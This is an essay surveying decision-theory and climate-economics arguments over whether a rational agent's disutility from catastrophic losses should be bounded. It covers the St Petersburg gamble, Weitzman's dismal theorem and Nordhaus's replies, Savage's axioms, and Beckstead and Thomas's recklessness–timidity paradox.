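In the St Petersburg gamble, somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2^(n−1) ducats. Each possible value of n adds half a ducat to the average prize, so the average is infinite. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, quote the mathematician Gabriel Cramer's 1728 remark that no reasonable person would pay 20 ducats to play. Cramer considered treating any prize above 2^24 ducats as no better than 2^24 ducats, which makes the gamble worth 13 ducats. The exact cap hardly matters, since raising it a thousandfold increases the value to only 18 ducats.

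Now suppose the player loses 2^n with probability 2^(−n). The player always loses at least 2, and the average loss is infinite. The bounded agent would pay 2.63 to avoid playing. For the unbounded agent, the first four possible results lower expected utility by 3.2, 13.4, 372 and 555,000, and later ones lower it by even more, so it would pay any amount to avoid playing.

We can make the unbounded agent's answer finite by stopping the game after a set number of flips. If the coin has not landed heads by then, the player loses the amount for the last flip.

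| Most flips allowed | Largest loss | Average loss | Bounded agent pays | Unbounded agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.57 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.63 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 2.63 | 29.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 2.63 | 1,018 |

With ten flips, the unbounded agent would accept a certain loss of 1,018 to avoid a 1 in 512 chance of losing 1,024. The size of the certain loss it would accept depends almost entirely on how many flips we allow.

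Without a stopping point, the agent also violates the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose it prefers losing 1 to losing 2. It should still prefer the first option if we add a small enough chance of playing the reversed game. But any chance of playing that game makes the first option infinitely bad. Arrow and Priebsch conclude that we must either exclude such gambles, which means excluding many fat-tailed distributions, or use a bounded utility function.

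### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that climate policy faces a similar problem. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption after climate damage is C. If relative risk aversion is 2, a common choice, the utility of C is −1/C plus a constant, and marginal utility is 1/C². For one more guaranteed unit of future consumption, society would give up an amount of present consumption equal to the average of 1/C² multiplied by a discount factor.

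This price is finite if the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. But we have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. When we average over its possible values, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails.

Suppose the logarithm of consumption falls by y. Under a Student-t distribution, the probability density of very large falls shrinks like a power of y, while marginal utility grows like e^(2y). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so average marginal utility is infinite. More data raises the power, but the average stays infinite. Weitzman shows that many other distributions whose spread is uncertain give the same result. He concludes that uncertainty about the worst outcomes may matter more for climate policy than the discount rate,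 which economists had been debating.

The infinity can come from extremely low levels of consumption. If the density falls like y^(−31), it is about 2 billion times lower at y = 40 than at y = 20, but marginal utility is about 2 × 10^17 times higher. At y = 20, consumption is already down to two billionths of its present level, so a person who now consumes $20,000 a year would have $0.00004 a year. Everybody would be dead at either level, but the formula still assigns the two outcomes different marginal utilities.

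Weitzman therefore sets a lower limit D on consumption, a starvation level at which utility reaches its minimum. He derives D from λ, the fraction of present consumption society would give up per unit of reduction in its risk of extinction, when the reduction is small. With relative risk aversion of 2, D is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. The dismal theorem states that the amount of present consumption society would give up for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does, however much data we have.

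### How the bound decides the policy

With this lower limit, society is a bounded agent. If it faces a probability p of extinction, the share of its consumption that it would pay to remove the risk is

pλ/(1 + pλ)

The product pλ is the probability of the disaster times the utility at stake. Weitzman calculates that society would pay about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% risk when λ is 1,000. The same formula gives very different answers for other values of λ:

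| λ | Lowest level of consumption, relative to the present | Share of consumption paid to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman takes 100 as a rough value for a single human life, based on studies of what people will pay for safety. He thinks the value for civilization, or for life on Earth, could be much higher, but nobody can observe how a society trades its own extinction against consumption. The societies in the table have the same attitude to ordinary risks and differ only in how bad their worst case is.

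In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

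Nordhaus explains the theorem using the example of a rule for how close to an earthquake fault people may build. As planners consider rarer and stronger earthquakes, the best distance usually changes less and less. Under the theorem's conditions, it would grow without limit, so no distance would be best. He adds that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they would give us no reason to choose one policy over another.

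Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) accepts that real societies would not pay everything they have, but argues that replacing infinity with a finite number only shifts the problem to choosing that number, because the recommended policy depends on it. The table supports this argument, at least for a risk of 0.5%. For a risk of one in a billion, society would pay no more than about 0.001% of its consumption even if λ were 10,000, so a finite limit does solve the asteroid problem.

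Weitzman argues that climate change belongs in the first group because he estimates a 5% probability that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% probability that it would cause more than 20°C. He calls these figures extremely crude. Nordhaus objects that Weitzman averaged the upper percentiles of 22 studies instead of combining the studies' distributions first. He also uses ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. Even if we knew the maximum warming, we would still have to estimate how much harm it would do.

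Suppose warming of 2.5°C would reduce consumption by 2%. Many climate models extrapolate from this to higher temperatures by dividing consumption by 1 + cT², where T is the warming in degrees and c is a constant. Weitzman prefers to multiply consumption by e^(−cT²), because he thinks the usual formula understates the harm from extreme heat. At 20°C, the first method leaves 43% of consumption and the second leaves 27%.

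| Effect of 20°C of warming | Share of consumption paid to remove a 1% chance of it |
|---|---|
| Consumption falls to 43% | 1.3% |
| Consumption falls to 27% | 2.6% |
| Extinction, with λ at 100 | 50% |
| Extinction, with λ at 1,000 | 91% |

In this example, the choice between the two damage formulas matters much less than whether such warming would end civilization and how bad that would be.

### Evidence from past collapses

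Nordhaus also estimated how fat the tail is from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If the chance that output falls below a fraction c of its earlier level is proportional to c^a, a higher a means that extreme collapses are rarer. Nordhaus estimated a at 4.22 for falls of more than about 15% and at 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative value, he concluded that the price of guaranteed consumption would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

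This threshold appears to be too high by 1. Nordhaus derived his condition using the exponent of the probability density, which is a − 1, but then inserted his estimate of a. The price is infinite when relative risk aversion is at least a. At a risk aversion of 2 the price is finite, but the margin is small for the worst collapses, where the estimate of a is 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75. Nordhaus notes that the true error is larger because his observations overlap.

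It is also unclear how much we can learn about a global collapse from national ones. A country in crisis can trade with its neighbours, receive aid from them or send refugees to them. Nordhaus thinks climate damage could hardly be worse for an economy than a world war or a genocide, but a catastrophe that affected every country at once would leave no unaffected country to help.

### Choosing a bounded utility function

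Buchholz and Schymura (2012) argue in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks* that expected utility theory gives catastrophes either too much or too little weight. With a plausible degree of risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate the decision even if its probability is negligible, which they call the tyranny of catastrophic risk. With low risk aversion, the catastrophe stops mattering as its probability approaches zero, which they call negligence.

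Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would reduce consumption from 1 to p², so less likely catastrophes are more severe. If relative risk aversion is 2, society would give up 99% of its consumption to remove the risk when p is 1%, and 99.99% when p is 0.01%. If relative risk aversion is 0.5, it would give up about 2% when p is 1%, and 0.02% when p is 0.01%. In an earlier version of the paper, Buchholz and Schymura (2010) concluded that only implausibly low risk aversion would rule out the tyranny of catastrophic risks.

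Relative risk aversion can vary with consumption. Arrow and Priebsch propose utility functions that are bounded above and below, and they link this property to relative risk aversion that rises with consumption. For example, the function 1 − e^(−2C) has a relative risk aversion of 2C, which is 2 at the present level of consumption (C = 1) and approaches zero as consumption falls to zero. A society with this function can be cautious about ordinary risks without treating zero consumption as infinitely bad.

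Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, attribute the dismal theorem to combining a utility function with a probability distribution that does not suit it. A function that works well at ordinary levels of consumption may work badly near zero. They identify the utility functions that give guaranteed future consumption a finite price under every distribution. If, as consumption increases, relative risk aversion never falls and absolute risk aversion never rises, these are the functions whose marginal utility stays finite as consumption approaches zero.

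A lower bound on utility is not enough to meet this condition. The square root of consumption is never below zero, but its slope at zero is infinite. Suppose a society with this utility function faces a 0.5% chance of having nothing. The price per unit it would pay for guaranteed consumption rises without limit as the guaranteed amount approaches zero, yet it would pay only 1% of its present consumption to remove the whole risk. Weitzman treats an infinite price and an unlimited willingness to pay as equivalent for his purposes. They are equivalent in his main example, but not when relative risk aversion is below 1, as it is here.

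Ikefuji and colleagues put two suitable utility functions, one of them exponential, into a simplified version of Nordhaus's climate model. They report that small, reasonable changes to the model's inputs have little effect on the best policies, and conclude that policymakers can still use cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks. This is useful once we have settled on a utility function, but changing the function is a harder test of whether the best policies stay much the same.

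If extinction is treated as zero consumption, a society with the utility function 1 − e^(−2C) would pay only 1.6% of its consumption to remove the 0.5% risk of extinction. In Weitzman's model, a society with the same risk aversion at present consumption would pay 33% if λ were 100. The exponential function is equivalent to setting λ at about 3.2, but nobody chose that value or compared it with what people pay to protect their lives. A modeller could add a separate penalty for extinction, but would have to choose its size.

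### People who refuse at any probability

Some people say they would refuse a fatal risk however small it was. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses experiments in which researchers asked people to imagine being offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was deadly. In 1998 about half the subjects refused.

An agent with finite utilities can refuse this offer if death is at least about a billion times as bad for it as the money is good. If its utility is linear in money, it must value its life at $220 trillion or more, while the usual estimates of the value of a life are between $1.7 million and $7 million. Blasco and Chichilnisky show that a risk-averse utility function can explain the refusal with a value of life in the usual range, because a person who is already that well off gains very little utility from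 another $220,000.

Some subjects in 1998, and again in 2009, said they would refuse to take the pill at any probability of death. No finite disutility of death can represent this preference. As the chance of death approaches zero, the expected utility of taking the pill approaches that of living with an extra $220,000, which is better than living without it. A person whose disutility of death is finite must therefore accept at some number of pills.

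Making death infinitely bad would not explain the refusals either. A person who refuses the pill still has some chance of dying that day, so both options would have an expected utility of minus infinity. The person would have no reason to prefer one option to the other, just as they would have no reason to look before crossing a road.

Blasco and Chichilnisky favour Graciela Chichilnisky's earlier rule, which takes a weighted average of expected utility and a separate term for rare catastrophes. That term counts in full as long as a catastrophe is possible, however unlikely it is. In Blasco and Chichilnisky's example, where a life is worth $3 million and utility is linear, the person never takes the pill if expected utility has a weight below about 93%. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) apply the rule to asteroids and global warming, where they find that using ordinary expected values would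 lead to doing nothing to prevent extinction. They show that following the rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome.

The explanation works only if refusing the pill is perfectly safe. If the person might also die after refusing, the catastrophe term counts against both options. Taking the pill then adds $220,000 and a one in a billion chance of death, and the person should accept. To explain the refusals, the rule would have to treat death from the pill differently from death in traffic. People may well see them differently, since taking the pill means deliberately risking death for money, while the risk of dying in traffic is part of ordinary life.

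The subjects did not have to swallow anything, and Blasco and Chichilnisky do not report how many refused at every probability. Some may have distrusted the stated odds or objected to taking money to risk their lives. The subjects' answers are evidence that people do not always weigh death by its probability, but weaker evidence that they would refuse real money for a risk smaller than those they take every day.

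## Should a rational agent's disutility be bounded?

Agents with bounded utility and agents with unbounded utility both make odd choices when the possible losses are extreme. Most arguments that a rational agent's utility must be bounded use gambles with infinitely many possible results or infinitely long series of choices, while the main argument against a bound uses only simple gambles with a single bad outcome.

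Some of these arguments support a floor on utility, some a ceiling, and some both. The difference matters because, if losses can grow without limit, only a floor forces an agent to seek risk over some range of outcomes.

### Ranking every gamble

In 1954 Leonard Savage published a set of axioms from which one can derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities. The agent ranks acts, each of which gives some outcome in every possible state of the world. Peter Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* contains a proof that these axioms imply bounded utility. Two consequences of the axioms are enough to show why:

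- If one act is worse than every possible outcome of another, it is at least as bad as that other act.
- If two acts differ only in an event that has some chance of happening, the one with the worse result in that event is worse.

If an agent's utility has no floor, some gambles, such as the reversed St Petersburg gamble, are worse for it than any certain loss. Slightly increasing the smallest loss in one of these gambles produces a second gamble. Each gamble is worse than every possible outcome of the other, so by the first principle they are equally bad. But by the second principle the altered gamble is worse. Unlimited gains lead to the same contradiction, so the axioms require utility to have both a floor and a ceiling.

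A defender of unbounded utility can deny that a rational agent must rank every act. Assa and Zimper quote Peter Wakker's view that this requirement is the main problem with Savage's axioms. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaces the restriction to bounded utility with a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, a preference between two acts must still hold when we cut off their extreme outcomes, provided the cutoff is far enough out. The agent can then have unbounded utility and still rank normal distributions and any others with a finite average. *Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post, gets a similar result from axioms weaker than Savage's, which some preferences with unbounded utility satisfy.

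### A gamble that is worse than itself

Paul Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without assuming that the agent can rank every pair of gambles, or even that it has a utility function. The post uses gains, but the argument works equally well with losses. Suppose an agent with linear utility faces the gamble in the first two columns, and we replace each possible loss with the coin flip in the third.

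| Loss | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Lose 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Lose 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | Lose 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | Lose 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is worse than the loss it replaces, so the new gamble should be worse than the old one. But the new gamble is the same as the old one, with a 1/2 chance of losing 0, a 1/4 chance of losing 1, a 1/8 chance of losing 3, and so on, so it would have to be worse than itself.

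The argument for a bound has three premises. The agent can face a series of losses, each more than twice as bad as the one before, no gamble is both better and worse than another, and making every part of a gamble worse makes the whole gamble worse. A defender of unbounded utility would reject the third premise for gambles with infinitely many parts. Since the argument works separately for gains and losses, it supports bounds on both utility and disutility.

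Christiano's second version uses a weaker form of the third premise but requires utility to be unbounded in both directions. Suppose an agent has a 1/2 chance of gaining 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair each gain with the next loss, every pair is bad on average. If we set aside the first gain and pair each loss with the next gain, every pair is good on average. The gamble therefore seems both worse and better than nothing. Either a floor or a ceiling would prevent this, so the second version alone gives no reason to prefer a floor. Christiano considers allowing arbitrarily bad outcomes but not arbitrarily good ones, and finds the asymmetry unappealing.

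Several commenters on the post reply that unbounded utility causes trouble only when extreme outcomes are too likely. In an example from a comment on another forum post, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, each planet in the universe is worth 1 and the probability that there are exactly n planets is 1/2^n, so utility has no upper limit but its average is only 2. With the signs reversed, an agent could dislike each further disaster as much as the last without facing an infinite average loss.

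This reply depends on very large losses being unlikely enough, and an agent cannot simply decide that they are. Christiano argues that a realistic agent should give some probability to facing a St Petersburg gamble, which would make the expected utility of all its options infinite. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that this kind of problem may arise in practice for people who value the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. The evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for the value of the future whose tails are so fat in both directions that it has no average. Ordinary expected value theory could not then rank any two options. A bound in one direction would give the distribution an average, but that average could be infinite for every option, which would not help to rank them. Wilkinson suggests that a stronger version of expected value theory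 may still be able to do so.

### Paying more after learning the answer

Savage's sure-thing principle says that if an agent would prefer one option whatever the answer to a question turned out to be, it should prefer that option before learning the answer. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) extends this principle to questions with infinitely many possible answers and shows that an agent with unbounded utility violates it. Its example is about a woman who owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game, but we can construct a similar one about losses.

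Suppose a woman with linear utility must play the reversed game, in which she loses 2^n with probability 1/2^n. For a fee of 50, she may switch to an identical game played with another coin. She declines, because the two games are equally bad. She then learns that she would lose 16 in the other game. A certain loss of 16 is better than a game with an infinite average loss, so she pays 100 to switch. She would have done so whatever the result, so she was certain to pay 100 for a switch she could have had for 50. If she had foreseen this, she might have paid not to learn the result.

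Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons to accept the sure-thing principle for questions with finitely many answers also apply to questions with infinitely many. An agent that violates either version can choose a strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another, and may want to avoid free information. Such questions are also ordinary, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see through a window. A defender of unbounded utility would have to accept the principle only for finitely many answers, or reject this kind of argument. Some philosophers reject it because they think rationality governs each moment separately.

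The extended principle rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, or at least twice as bad. This limits both gains and losses, but it does not require utilities to be bounded real numbers. Russell and Isaacs describe a person for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. An agent could similarly treat torture as infinitely worse than any headache, as long as disutility was limited within each category. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) represents such preferences by ordered lists of bounded numbers, in which later numbers matter only when earlier ones are tied.

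### An infinite series of bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds attractive one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines one that the philosopher Vann McGee devised against agents with unbounded utility. In a simplified version, somebody flips a coin until it lands heads. Each bet is on one flip, and the later bets are cancelled once heads appears.

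| Flip | Loss in utility if heads | Gain in utility if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| n | 2^n − 1 | 2^n |

Every bet is favourable, but the agent ends up 1 worse off no matter when the first heads comes, and the chance that heads never comes is zero. For example, if the first heads comes on the third flip, the agent gains 2 and 4 and then loses 7.

This version needs no large losses overall. Somebody who accepts only the first ten bets has a 1 in 1,024 chance of gaining 2,046 and otherwise loses 1. A ceiling on utility would prevent the trap, but a floor at −1 would not. No series of this kind can trap an agent that has a ceiling and starts from a guaranteed outcome. Fatou's lemma implies that the average utility of its final position is at least as high as the level its average utility approaches as it accepts more bets. If we reverse all the signs, the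 agent can secure a gain of 1 by accepting every bet, although each one is unfavourable. An agent without a floor might miss this gain by refusing the bets, but nobody would have taken anything from it. McGee's argument therefore gives much less support to a lower bound than to an upper one.

Nobody can make infinitely many bets. McGee accepted this but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices. Russell and Isaacs put his puzzle in a class of problems where every strategy is worse than some other. In the example, accepting eleven bets is better on average than accepting ten, and accepting twelve is better still. Russell and Isaacs do not think an agent is especially to blame for choosing a bad strategy when no strategy is best. A defender of unbounded utility can therefore deny that an infinite series of good choices must have a good result.

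### Ten times the suffering for a slightly lower risk

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person will almost certainly die that night, with less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

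Every exchange looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive properties:

- **Recklessness:** it recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of something vastly better.
- **Timidity:** it sometimes allows a person to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
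- **Non-transitivity:** it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

They also describe the corresponding attitudes to losses, in a short passage about years of suffering. A negatively reckless person would rather suffer for many years for certain than face a tiny chance of suffering for vastly longer. A negatively timid person refuses to accept a slightly higher probability of suffering in exchange for much less of it. In expected value theory, negative timidity corresponds exactly to a lower bound on value, and negative recklessness to the lack of one.

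To see where an agent with bounded disutility changes its preference, suppose that x years of suffering have a disutility of x/(x + 100), which is always below 1.

| Years of suffering | Probability | Expected disutility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.9064 |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.9861 |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.9940 |
| 1 million | 99.4% | 0.9939 |
| 10 million | 99.3% | 0.9930 |

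The agent prefers a 99.4% chance of a million years to a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. It would also accept the last row if the suffering lasted 10^50,000 years instead of 10 million. In general, if an outcome has disutility d and the limit is D, the agent will accept any worsening, however large, in return for cutting the probability by a fraction greater than 1 − d/D. This fraction shrinks as d approaches D.

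Another argument from Beckstead and Thomas also has a version for losses. It starts with a 10% chance of 1,000 years of suffering and replaces this with a 9.9% chance of 10,000 years and a 0.1% chance of 999 years. The new prospect seems clearly worse, because the suffering, if it happens, is almost certain to be ten times longer and can at best be one year shorter. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of 10^1,003 years and no other suffering. If this is no worse than the original prospect, as a negatively timid view may imply, then at least one of the changes did not make things worse. In that change, a 0.1% chance of being spared one year makes up for a 9.9% chance of suffering ten times longer.

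An agent with bounded disutility can also take extreme risks for trivial benefits. Suppose a coin flip gives it 10^10 years of misery on heads and an hour of happiness on tails. If 10^10 years of misery puts its utility close enough to the lower bound, it would accept an increase to 10^80 years on heads in exchange for one more second of happiness on tails. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for bad outcomes than for good ones. They also doubt that value has a lower bound, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

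Beckstead and Thomas's argument against a floor on utility depends on transitivity. Rejecting transitivity has a serious drawback, since an agent whose preferences run in a circle may pay for a series of exchanges that leaves it where it started. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject it, but they think the alternatives make it reasonable to take that option more seriously.

### Suffering in a distant galaxy

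If an agent's utility depends on everything that happens in the world, its choices may depend on how bad things already are in places it cannot affect. Suppose that x people suffering has a disutility of x/(x + 1 million). In a distant galaxy, either a billion people are suffering or nobody is, with equal probability. The agent must choose between two risks on Earth:

- a 0.1% chance that a billion people will suffer, which can happen only if nobody is suffering in the distant galaxy
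- a 50% chance that any number of people will suffer, however large, which happens exactly when a billion people are suffering there

The first risk adds about 0.001 to expected disutility, and the second adds at most 0.0005. The agent therefore chooses the second, although it is 500 times more likely to cause suffering on Earth and could cause far more of it. The distant suffering has already brought the agent so close to its floor that further suffering adds little disutility.

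Beckstead and Thomas make this objection using happy lives. They add that a bounded agent may focus on very unlikely possibilities. In their example, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but cannot quite rule out that somebody faked them. A bounded agent might ignore a benefit to everyone alive in favour of a benefit to a few people that matters only if the records are false. Likewise, if the past was almost certainly horrific, the agent might focus on the slight chance that it was fine, because new harm would make much difference only in that case.

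*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that unbounded value does not fully avoid this problem. The objection assumes separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Suppose W is a gamble in which 2^n people suffer with probability 1/2^n. X and Y each have the same probabilities but one fewer victim in every case, so each is better than W. By separability, X here and Y in a distant galaxy should together be better than W in both places.

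But X and Y can depend on the same coin flips as W, plus one extra flip. If the extra flip lands heads, X has 1 victim and Y has 2 × 2^n − 1. If it lands tails, these numbers swap. The probabilities for X and Y are each unchanged, but together they always have 2 × 2^n victims, as many as two copies of W. So if value is unbounded, we must give up either separability or the assumption that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter. *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, describes the second option, in which an agent is not indifferent between two gambles with identical probabilities.

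This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Russell's contradiction requires a gamble with an infinite average, but the bounded agent in the example goes wrong with a coin flip and two simple risks. Russell notes that a restricted version of separability can still support the case against bounds and does not claim to have settled the question.

### Moving the floor further away

A bounded agent could avoid most of these problems in practice if the bound on its disutility were very large. Suppose that x deaths have a disutility of x/(1 + x/10^15), which is almost exactly x until x becomes enormous and never exceeds 10^15. The deaths of all 8 billion people alive today would then have a disutility of more than 99.999% of 8 billion. The agent would accept an unlimited worsening of that disaster only if the disaster also became about 125,000 times less likely.

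But this agent is almost reckless. It would let 900 people die for certain to remove a one in a trillion chance of a disaster that would kill 10^18 future people. It would never accept more than 1,000 certain deaths to remove any risk of that probability, but many people would find 900 too many. According to a comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like insensitivity to scale, while a much higher bound leaves the agent practically unbounded.

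Somebody who isn't sure whether disutility has a limit may have to act as if it doesn't. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that divides its confidence among several moral theories and maximizes expected utility. They assume that the agent prefers one option to another if it is at least as good according to every theory and better according to at least one. The agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with positive weights. If outcomes can be bad without limit according to one theory, and the same outcomes are bad according to the others, the sum has no lower limit either, however small that theory's weight. An agent can avoid this by following the theory it finds most credible, but it then ignores every other theory.

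Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that, with a few weak assumptions, it leads an agent to prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They imagine an advanced civilization that gives up a utopia to continue research into infinite value long after becoming almost certain that it is impossible. A negatively reckless civilization could similarly use all its resources to reduce a tiny chance of infinite suffering.

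### Ignoring very small probabilities

An agent could keep unbounded utility and avoid recklessness by ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Which outcomes the agent ignores depends on how finely we describe them. A 50% chance of a serious accident is well above any sensible threshold, but the probability of each specific way the accident could happen may be below it.

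They propose a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst ends of a distribution except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the agent ignores the worst 1 in 100,000 cases, however it describes them. Like a value-at-risk limit, this rule is barely affected by the size of losses beyond the threshold.

Tail discounting also gives too much importance to small differences in probability near the threshold. Causing 10^80 lives of suffering with a probability just below the threshold would be no worse than causing one such life with a probability just above it. The agent remains reckless about probabilities above the threshold. If it ignores probabilities below 0.00001, it still treats a large enough loss with a probability of 0.000011 as worse than any given certain loss.

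Many risks that are small enough to ignore separately can be large together. Suppose 100,000 independent factories each have a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An owner who applies the threshold to each factory alone ignores every risk, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 59%. The owner could avoid this by considering all the factories together, but if each factory had a different owner, each owner would still ignore their own factory's risk.

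### When other people bear the loss

People have some authority over how they value their own losses, and they can appeal to it to defend a lower bound on their utility. An agent that decides for others cannot defend a bound in the same way, because the harm to those people keeps growing after the agent's utility has stopped falling.

Suppose a government must choose between two policies for a city of 1 million people. Under the first, exactly 10,000 people, chosen at random, will die. Under the second, there is a 1.1% chance that everybody will die. Every resident has a 1% chance of dying under the first policy and a 1.1% chance under the second, so everyone who cares only about their own survival prefers the first. But if x deaths have a disutility of x/(x + 1,000) for the government, its expected disutility is 0.909 under the first policy and 0.011 under the second, so it prefers the second.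 It would prefer even a 90% chance that everybody dies to the first policy.

This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires an agent to prefer an option that gives everyone better prospects. A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* cites Petra Kosonen's 2022 work for the claim that bounded utility can violate the principle. A government that considers one disaster with many victims much worse than the same number of separate deaths can also violate it, by accepting a higher risk for each person to avoid a catastrophe. The violation alone therefore doesn't show that utility must be unbounded. But the catastrophe-averse government could at least say that it was protecting the city's survival. The government with bounded utility endangers the whole city because it hardly distinguishes 10,000 deaths from a million.

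A defender could say that the bound reflects the government's attitude to risk, and that the government still considers every death equally bad. Beckstead and Thomas note that expected utility theory allows this, since the utility that guides a choice may be bounded even if the value of the outcomes is not. This defence is easier to accept when people risk their own lives. When others bear the risk, the government needs a reason to impose its risk-seeking on them, and in the example every one of them could object.

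Introspection gives little support to a low bound on the disutility of harm to others. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends bounded utility partly on the ground that, when its author imagines better utopias or worse dystopias, each change seems to matter less than the one before. But people are bad at judging large numbers. Russell and Isaacs cite a study in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. Someone who feels much the same about a million deaths and a billion may be unable to imagine the difference. There may well be a limit to how bad one person's life can be in a given time, but that would not limit the total harm if the number of people could grow without limit.

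The arguments from infinite gambles apply no matter who bears the losses, so a government may need a floor on its utility to avoid contradictions. But they require only that a floor exist somewhere, and cannot justify one that affects choices between 10,000 deaths and a million. If an agent can harm only the people now alive, it can count every death equally and its utility will still be bounded below, because the number of possible deaths is finite. This bound will never make it seek risk. If its choices could affect an unlimited number of future people, its utility must either fall without limit or level off at some point, and the people beyond that point would have good reason to object that their deaths counted for almost nothing.

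An agent could also apply the bound only to harm it causes. Suffering in a distant galaxy would then no longer affect its choices. But an agent that had already caused a disaster close to its limit would have almost no reason to avoid causing another.
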